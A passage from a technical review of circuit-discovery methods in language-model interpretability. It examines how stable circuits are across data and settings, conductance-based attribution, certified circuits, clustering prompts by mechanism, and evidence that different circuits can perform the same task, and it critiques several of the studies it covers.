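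Average error was 0.44 for bootstrap samples and 0.30 for new data. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise to small variations in the data, but the IOI circuit in Llama-Instruct already had an error of 0.69 on the original dataset, without any resampling. The bootstrap and new-data tests therefore probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. The overlaps also suggest this, because circuits from two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as circuits from two fresh samples of the same size.

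### When the settings change

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. For Greater-Than in Llama-Instruct, the most typical of seven circuits had 28 edges. When they took the median of the edge scores instead of the sum, and patched in counterfactual activations instead of averages, they got a circuit of 10 edges, only 3 of which were among the 28 (an overlap of 0.086).

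Another test used counterfactuals for GPT-2 small made by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of around 0.2. Changing the strength changes what is being measured, because the components that respond to a large disturbance may differ from those that respond to a small one, and using more prompts would not remove that difference.

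*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covers one task in GPT-2 small, describes a circuit search as a combination of eight choices, including the metric, the ablation, the prompt variant and the size threshold. The circuits it found changed with these choices but were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42. The search therefore captures something about the model.

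*CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the circuit search under many configurations, counts how often each edge appears, and uses the counts to sort the edges into a core, a contingent group and noise. The counts depend on which configurations the researcher includes, so appearing in 90% of them does not mean an edge has a 90% probability of belonging to the mechanism.

### A better estimate of each edge

If gradient estimates add noise, a better estimate should make circuits more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) for this purpose. It takes the same small steps from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one as EAP-IG, but combines the gradients with the activations differently:

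integrated gradients = (total change in the activation) · (average gradient)

conductance = Σ (gradient at a step) · (change in the activation during that step)

The results are the same if the activation changes at a constant rate. If it doesn't, integrated gradients can credit an edge for a large change in its activation that had no effect on the metric.

Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the output is the sum of two branches and the input rises from 0 to 3. The first branch's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1 over these stretches, so the branch adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the output. The second branch's activation rises steadily by 3 with a gradient of 1/3 throughout, so it adds 1. Conductance returns these two numbers. Integrated gradients multiplies each branch's total rise in activation by its average gradient, which gives 5/3 · 2/3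 = 10/9 for the first branch and 3 · 1/3 = 1 for the second, so it wrongly ranks the first branch above the second.

Integrated gradients lacks additive order preservation. This property requires that if an output is a sum of branches, and patching branch A changes the output more than patching branch B, then A gets the larger absolute score. Conductance has this property because adding up gradient times change along the whole path gives each branch's total contribution. The residual stream is a sum of this kind, but later layers transform it non-linearly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right order across a whole transformer. The theorem also concerns correct ranking rather than variance, and the two differ because a method could be perfectly stable while choosing the same wrong edges on every dataset.

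Wu and colleagues therefore measured stability separately. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They searched each sentence template separately because they had found that circuits differ between templates.

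CEAP's overlap was higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's, though the evidence is in curves for each model and template, with no overall figure. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but not consistently more so, so its stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

This supports the idea that part of the instability comes from the estimator. Wu and colleagues used single templates and 200 gradient steps for both methods, so it is unclear how much of the instability in the earlier bootstrap tests CEAP would remove. Even a perfect estimator would not remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects.

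### Keeping only what survives deletion

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept that the search is noisy and keep only the components that it selects reliably. Their procedure works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability and run the search on the rest. Do this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
2. For each component, count the share of runs that selected it.
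3. Include the component if a statistical test shows that this share is above a threshold, such as 95%. Exclude it if the share of runs that left it out is above the threshold. Otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

The guarantee rests on a short argument. Suppose the deletion probability is 0.6 and someone adds one image to the dataset. In 60% of runs, the random deletion removes the new image and the search gets the same data as before. The image can therefore change the result in at most 40% of runs. If 95% of runs selected a component before the addition, at least 55% still do, which is a majority. With two new images, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected, and the worst case drops to 31%. The guarantee therefore covers one edit. In general, the number of edits it covers is

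r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where τ is the threshold and p is the deletion probability. An edit can add, remove or replace one example.

The paper's theorem is stronger than this argument supports. It states that a component above the threshold keeps its place after the edit, but the proof establishes only that the majority doesn't switch sides, and a majority can be 55% rather than 95%. Suppose a search always selects a certain neuron unless one particular image is present. Once someone adds that image, only 60% of runs select the neuron, so the procedure abstains. The proof also gives no guarantee for components on which the procedure abstained before the edit, so an edit could bring some of them into the circuit.

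Covering more edits requires deleting more data. With a deletion probability of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.95, the guarantee covers 59 edits, but a typical run on 50 images keeps at most one image, and the circuits became less accurate. With 1,000 images per class, circuits with the same guarantee did better than ordinary ones on all five image datasets that Anani and colleagues tested. The procedure can save the scores for each image and reuse them, so a thousand runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search.

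For GPT-2 small, the main benefit was smaller circuits. On Greater-Than, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits while using 1% of the model's edges instead of 4%.

### Certified circuits on shifted images

The main image experiments used ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 50 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The guarantee covered one edit to each set of 50 photographs. It did not cover using the circuit on a different kind of image, so the results on shifted datasets are purely empirical.

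Anani and colleagues set every channel outside a class's circuit to zero and measured the share of that class's images that the network still classified correctly. The table gives the best score over all circuit sizes.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the same photographs as in the search | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
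| OOD-CV, unusual poses, settings and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the ImageNet classes | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The certified circuits were also smaller in every row. On ImageNet, they kept 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuits. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement. When Anani and colleagues included every channel that more than half of the runs had selected, the resulting circuits did better than those from a single search but worse than those built with the 95% threshold.

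They conclude that certified circuits are closer to the concept and contain fewer accidental features of the 50 photographs. The scores can't establish this, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The full model classifies only 7% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, so a circuit that gets 94% right is not reproducing the model's behaviour on them. It may lack the channels that favour other classes. On ImageNet-O, a high score can't indicate correct recognition, since the objects belong to none of the classes.

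Anani and colleagues also repeated the search on each shifted dataset and measured the overlap with the original circuit for the same class. This is better evidence of stability because it doesn't depend on the accuracy score. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap and less spread than ordinary ones, with the largest gains on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlaps varied widely for both methods.

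The gains in accuracy also depended on the search method and the network. On ImageNet-A, certification raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.94 when the search scored channels by gradient-based relevance, but only from 0.24 to 0.28 when it used their rank on each image. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the best accuracies with and without certification differed by at most about two percentage points.

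## The case for splitting a dataset before locating anything

An average over prompts describes them well only if the model handles them all in roughly the same way. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.2 on half the prompts in a dataset and no effect on the other half. Its average effect is 0.1, which is not its effect on any prompt, and more data would not change that. The variation comes from the model using one mechanism for half of the data and another for the rest, not from noise.

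In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) argue that researchers should look for groups of examples that the model processes differently before they search for a circuit. In the usual workflow, researchers define a task, build a dataset for it, average the edge scores across examples and return one circuit. They don't check whether the model processes all the examples alike, and the workflow returns only one circuit even if the model doesn't.

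### Two tasks in one circuit

To test how the usual workflow handles two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed pairs of tasks drawn from IOI, addition ("10 + 50 ="), entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name the contents of one box. In sequence completion, the model must continue a repeated list of names. For each pair, they ran EAP-IG separately on 600 prompts from each task and on an even mixture of 600. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges, and they measured its faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from each task.

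Each cell below gives the score on task A, then the score on task B.

| Tasks A and B | Model | Circuit from A | Circuit from B | Circuit from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, entity binding | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Entity binding, sequence completion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80, 0.26 | −0.02, 0.62 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| IOI, sequence completion | GPT-2 small | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |

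In Llama, the arithmetic and entity-binding circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works on both. Someone who saw only that circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Across all ten combinations of model and task pair, no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases.

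The mixed arithmetic and entity-binding circuit can do this because it is mostly a combination of parts from the two single-task circuits, rather than a third mechanism that handles both tasks. Of its edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither. Mondorf et al. (2025) had already compared the circuits for ten string-editing operations and found that they could be combined through set operations to represent more complex abilities.

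All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit and 83% of the entity-binding circuit. It is missing more than half of the arithmetic circuit but scores no lower on arithmetic. Llama has roughly a million edges, and 5% of them (about 50,000) is evidently more than addition requires, which leaves room for a second mechanism. A tighter size limit might have lowered the mixed circuit's score on one of the tasks, which would have revealed the mixture.

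Averaging edge scores over a mixed dataset weights each task by its share of the prompts. Suppose one edge scores 0.10 on arithmetic and 0 on entity binding, while another scores 0.02 on both. In an even mixture, the first edge averages 0.05 and ranks higher. If arithmetic makes up only a tenth of the prompts, it averages 0.01 and ranks lower. The circuit can therefore omit a mechanism that matters on only a few prompts.

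Rai and colleagues varied the proportions of tasks in the data in steps of 10% and found that a task didn't need a large share for the mixed circuit to handle it. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's faithfulness when IOI made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%. In Llama, the mixed circuits stayed close to the single-task circuits at most proportions and failed on a task only when the data contained none of it.

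The search method also affects the result. With plain edge attribution patching, the pattern held for seven of nine pairs. One exception was arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Exact patching, which they could run only on GPT-2 small, agreed with EAP-IG. They conclude that a search can merge two mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, but that this doesn't happen in every mixture.

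### Several versions of one task

Researchers are unlikely to mix addition with sentences about boxes by accident, but a single task might also contain several mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of their four tasks, varying features such as the number of people, the word order or the position of the box in question. They found a circuit for each version and ran transfer tests between versions that differed in one respect, for a total of 136 pairs across the three models.

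A transfer counts as a failure if the transferred circuit scores lower than the version's own circuit by more than a noise floor. The floor comes from 2,000 comparisons, each between a circuit's scores on two random resamples of the test prompts. It is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded, and its median was 0.056.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
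| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion transferred every time, which means a change in the prompt doesn't always involve a different mechanism.

One of the largest failures came from asking Qwen about different positions in a list of eight boxes. On prompts about the last box, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-box prompts scored 0.27. On prompts about the first box, the last-box circuit scored 1.22, higher than the first-box circuit, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer. (The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results give 0.80.)

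Rai and colleagues suggest that transfer may be one-way because one mechanism includes the other, or because the two are distinct but overlap. A third possibility is that the search found a poor circuit for one version. They compared two-item lists separated by commas with the same lists separated by full stops. In Qwen, the full-stop circuit scored 0.45 on its own prompts and 0.53 on the comma prompts, while the comma circuit scored 1.07 and 1.10 respectively. This transfer is also one-way, but the simplest explanation is that the full-stop circuit is poor on both sets of prompts.

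The noise floor doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of search prompts. When Rai and colleagues searched two separate halves of the same version's data, the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.58. Between versions, the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Circuits found from two samples of one version therefore differ in structure almost as much as circuits from different versions.

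The counts also don't distinguish small failures from large ones. In arithmetic, no borrowed circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way. Overshooting never counts as a failure. In Qwen, the circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, almost twice the effect of the full model, but this still counts as a successful transfer.

Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms than failure in one. A circuit that is poor everywhere can't cause two-way failure, because the other version's circuit would easily match it on the poor circuit's own prompts. Replacing the names in IOI with labels such as "Person X" caused two-way failure in all three models. Three of the other four cases of two-way failure involve the last position in entity binding.

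These circuits are less separate than the ones for arithmetic and entity binding. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the lettered prompts, while the circuit for letters scored 0.83. On names, the circuit for letters scored 0.60, while the circuit for names scored 0.73. The two versions probably share part of a mechanism.

### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, data-driven circuit discovery, adds a grouping step before the search. They tested one way of doing it:

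1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG, and don't average the scores.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. This gives every prompt a long list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers and sort the prompts into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group centre.
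4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.
5. Test every circuit on held-out prompts, and compare the results with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. If the model uses different mechanisms for different groups, each circuit should work well on some prompts and badly on others.

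In all three models, when the dataset mixed several tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task. GPT-2 small's data formed four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence completion prompts, and the circuits for one task scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks. This was an easy test, though, because sorting the prompts by their wording would probably have separated the tasks too.

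Separating versions of one task was harder. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically returned ten for datasets with two or three versions, so Rai and colleagues supplied the right number. On the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one version, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment.

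The circuits from these groups were less distinct than the groups themselves. They were clearly divided in four of the seven pairs and weakly divided in a fifth, while random groups produced a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The method also split the comma and full-stop prompts in Qwen evenly between groups, which supports the view that their one-way transfer came from a poor search.

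Some datasets may not divide into distinct groups. In Qwen, the overlap between entity-binding circuits fell gradually, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last. The clustering isolated the two end positions and scattered the middle ones, as expected if the mechanism changes gradually.

Splitting also leaves less data for each search. Dividing 600 prompts into 7 groups leaves about 86 per group, and dividing them into 11, as the method did for Llama, leaves about 55. The researcher may then avoid mixing mechanisms but get a larger sampling error.

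Rai and colleagues call their groups hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, which depend on whether edge scores reflect what the model computes. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. This is a practical obstacle for anyone whose data change, because they would need to know which existing circuit applies to the new prompts.

### Templates and steering

Wu and colleagues reached a similar view while trying to explain why rephrasing a prompt changes the circuit. They used their conductance method to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, all for one task but written in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the two. The circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

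They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the same task in endless ways. This would limit steering (changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal parts), because an intervention that works on the templates a researcher has tested might not work on others.

Wu and colleagues' most striking example compares two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The metric is the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit scored −0.22. They say that this circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction to the intended one.

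This doesn't follow from the numbers. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A borrowed circuit with no effect would therefore probably have scored below zero too, and the example doesn't include the counterfactual prompt's own score. The example does show that the transfer failed. In the reverse direction, the second prompt's circuit scored 0.26 on the first prompt, where the full model scored 0.35, although the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.13. Circuits with different edges can perform the same function, so low overlap alone doesn't mean that a circuit won't transfer.

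Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, would make the model use one circuit for all templates. Earlier researchers had found that sparse training makes circuits smaller. The test used two Python tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif".

A comparison of the most closely matched sparse and ordinary models gave no sign of merging. The average overlap between templates on the quotation mark task was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the "else" and "elif" task, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the models may only have been reusing the same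 few parts for unrelated purposes.

### From tasks to families of prompts

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also find that circuits depend on the prompt, but they are more optimistic that these circuits can be described. They suggest finding a circuit for every prompt, sorting the prompts into families with similar circuits, and studying one representative circuit from each family, the one with the smallest average distance from the others.

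ACC++ needs no counterfactual prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer. To find out why each attention head attends to a particular token, it splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components along particular directions, then removes the most important ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold that the researcher chooses. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process further upstream.

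Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, covering 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. They kept the prompts that each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families according to which name came first, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller families according to wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they divided only weakly by name order, and circuits for prompts with the same wording differed from one another about as much as circuits across the whole dataset.

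The GPT-2 families differ partly in the signals the same head receives. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, copies the correct name whether it comes first or second. When that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark. When the correct name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model generated these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, not conclusive.

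Comparing only heads would miss much of this difference. The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared edges together with the directions that carry the signal, and less clear when they compared only components or only edges. How finely a researcher divides the model therefore partly determines whether a dataset seems to contain one mechanism or several.

The grouping experiments by Rai and colleagues partly match these results. Their method also separated most GPT-2 prompts by name order, but it grouped both orders together in Qwen and Llama. Prompt families defined for one model may be wrong for another, even on the same task.

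In GPT-2 small, the evidence suggests that circuits fall into a few families rather than varying endlessly, since 15 wordings of IOI produced only two main groups of circuits and the agreement templates of Wu and colleagues also produced two. Gemma is the largest of the three models that Franco and colleagues studied, and its families are the least distinct. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than name order and wording. If other large models do the same, researchers may need so many families that each representative circuit covers only a few prompts.

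## The case that different circuits can do the same work

Splitting a dataset guards against overlooking a mechanism, but it is also a mistake to infer two mechanisms just because a search returned two circuits. The weaker objection to that inference is that the model has one mechanism for the task, which many sets of edges describe equally well. The stronger objection is that there is no single mechanism, and several nearly separate circuits can each do the task. The weaker objection could be true even if the stronger one is false.

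### One mechanism, many circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues defend the weaker version. They kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model must then produce the target word. The words are random, so copying a rare word should take the same operation as copying a common one.

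They used five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, from Pythia, an open model family with public training data. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they drew three datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. This could mean the models handle rare and common words differently. But even circuits from the same band differed a lot in the larger models, much like the bootstrap circuits of Méloux and colleagues.

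To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Strict core's share of circuit accuracy | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
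| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The added edges helped the other bands 81–97% as much as they helped their own. The experiment seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the strict core, although the paper describes them as edges found in only one band. In every model, the gain matches the whole gap between the strict core and the complete circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one band contribute almost nothing. If the experiment did add all the remaining edges, the result shows that complete circuits transfer between bands but provides little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

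A looser core, made up of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, gives clearer evidence. It closed at least 99% of the gap in the four models above 70M. The strict core does badly in the largest model because the search often has several edges to choose from and doesn't always pick the same one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found similar redundancy in IOI circuits from eight other models, where the median share of edges that mattered individually was 0%.

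Each circuit kept a small advantage on its own band, between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the counterfactual activations, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduced every gain to 0.004 or less, so there was hardly any advantage left to detect. Under mean ablation, the 1.4B model gained 0.141 on the circuit's own band and 0.093 on the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is compatible with some specialisation.

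They also swapped internal states between bands by saving the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserting it into a run on a prompt from another band. In models above 70M, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model, where the state probably already contains the answer. Two different mechanisms would both have to write their answers in a form that the final layers can use, so a late swap could succeed even if the mechanisms differed.

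The models did settle on rare words later than on common ones, at 78–90% of their depth compared with 61–72%. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain the delay.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

How good a circuit appears also depends on which activations the evaluation leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. Edge-level evaluation sends A's clean activation only to B, while C receives the counterfactual one. Source-level evaluation sends A's clean activation to both, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

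In the 1.4B model, the strict core had an accuracy of about 0.12 at edge level and 0.97 at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate whole components or sources, which can make an incomplete circuit look faithful.

The 85-point gap applies to the strict core, which lacks most of what the task requires. Complete circuits in the same model scored 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. But source-level evaluation can still hide differences between circuits that share components but not connections, because it restores edges that neither search selected.

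### A control with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no functional difference is informative only if it can detect such differences when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and answer from a table memorised in training.

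In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke the copying rule but not the memorised one, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also transferred almost perfectly between datasets, whereas the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

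So the procedure can detect two mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Mechanisms in pretrained models may share far more of their parts. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) examined five such models and found that circuits for language tasks and arithmetic tasks overlapped little and transferred poorly, so transfer can fail there too. But circuits for different tasks are easier to tell apart than two mechanisms for one task.

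### Two circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) defend the stronger version, rejecting the assumption that each capability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism. They repeated the circuit search on the same task without varying the prompts, and rewarded each new circuit for differing from the earlier ones.

They started from DiscoGP, a mask-learning method introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). It looks for a small set of edges that performs the task with every other edge set to zero, and whose removal makes the rest of the model perform badly. Chen and colleagues call such a set a sheaf, to distinguish it from circuits that may need activations from another prompt to work. Their method, overlap-aware sheaf repulsion, adds a fourth term to the quantity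 that training minimises:

loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

The overlap term is the sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges e in earlier circuits, divided by the total number of edges in the model. As in other mask-learning methods, σ(lₑ) is edge e's trainable weight between 0 and 1. An edge from an earlier circuit therefore carries a larger penalty than a new one, and the search should reuse it only if the benefit outweighs the extra penalty.

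On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits that both chose the right name on 100% of prompts. Circuit A had 1,158 edges and circuit B had 1,289. They shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other benchmark tasks, with accuracies of at least 91% and overlaps between 5% and 11%.

They describe these overlaps as close to chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of the same sizes would share

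1,158 · 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

Their union would contain about 2,401 edges, so the expected overlap is 46 / 2,401, or 1.9%. The two circuits share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Some excess is unsurprising because a working circuit, unlike a random set of edges, must connect the input to the output.

The penalty accounts for much of the difference between A and B. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. A and B also differ less in their components than in their edges, so they mostly connect shared components in different ways. A uses 68% of the components and B uses 73%, with an overlap of 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes.

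Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for IOI, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They take this as evidence against a common core. But each circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Intersections of this kind also reach more than 90% accuracy on their own with just 11 edges. These results look more like a small core surrounded by interchangeable edges than 20 unrelated mechanisms.

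### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit from those 11 edges that still produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of two that make the right answer less likely. In the intact model, it attends to a name and lowers that name's logit. In the three-edge circuit, zero ablation removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, leaving only information about what to copy. The head must therefore attend equally to every earlier token. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, which leaves the other name, the right answer, ahead. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, using a head that works against the right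 answer in the intact model.

Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is necessary, since removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. They present this as a result about the three-edge circuit, but they removed the edges from the full model. In the circuit, the edges form a single chain, so removing any of them would disconnect the output from the prompt.

Their second argument is that the three edges seem essential only because IOI combines two kinds of prompt. When they prohibited all three edges, the search could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they divided the prompts by the order of the names and ran the search on each group separately, it found sparse circuits that worked without those edges. However, dividing the prompts also makes the task easier. In one group the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and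 in the other it is always the second, so a circuit could answer by position without detecting which name repeats.

### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits, unlike the backup heads Wang and colleagues found, are already present and active in normal operation. But most of their evidence comes from running a circuit with the rest of the model silenced, which can't show that the circuit is active when the whole model runs.

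The removal results make it doubtful that A and B are independent routes. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges intact, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the level of guessing between two names. B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the circuits have an important part in common. Or B may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also selects for circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the result doesn't rule out independent routes elsewhere in the model.

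Choosing which parts of a network to keep can create a computation. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that an untrained network reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%, after researchers set selected weights to zero. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), a mask over random weights matched the performance of a dense network. The weights in both cases were untrained, so the selection must have supplied the ability. A mask over 32,500 edges allows much less freedom than a mask over every weight, but selecting edges could still create some of the computation.

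*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A set of attention heads with near-zero importance scores retained 69.9% of the model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero. Removing the same heads from the full model reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that the selected heads duplicate work done elsewhere.

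A direct control would be to run the overlap-aware search on a copy of GPT-2 with randomised weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for interpretability methods generally. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish. If the search also found accurate circuits in the randomised model, accuracy in isolation would be weak evidence of what GPT-2 learned. Chen and colleagues do not report this control.

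The reason for using zero ablation is that counterfactual activations still carry much of the original information, such as the grammar of the sentence, so a circuit that relies on them isn't doing the whole task alone. But the choice of ablation method has a large effect on the results. In repeated ACDC runs that differed only in the order of the attention heads, circuits found with counterfactual activations averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. Circuits found with zero ablation averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run.

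### Choosing the right name and matching the model

Accuracy is also a coarse test of whether two circuits do the same thing. On IOI, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.01 on every prompt would score 100%, even though Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the full model. Chen and colleagues don't report how closely the outputs of A and B match the full model's.

One of their own experiments suggests that this matters. They ran Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method, with two training targets and different random seeds. When the target was only to favour the right name, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.064. When the target was to match the model's whole output distribution, it was 0.34. On a task about Python docstrings, the corresponding figures were 0.109 and 0.344.

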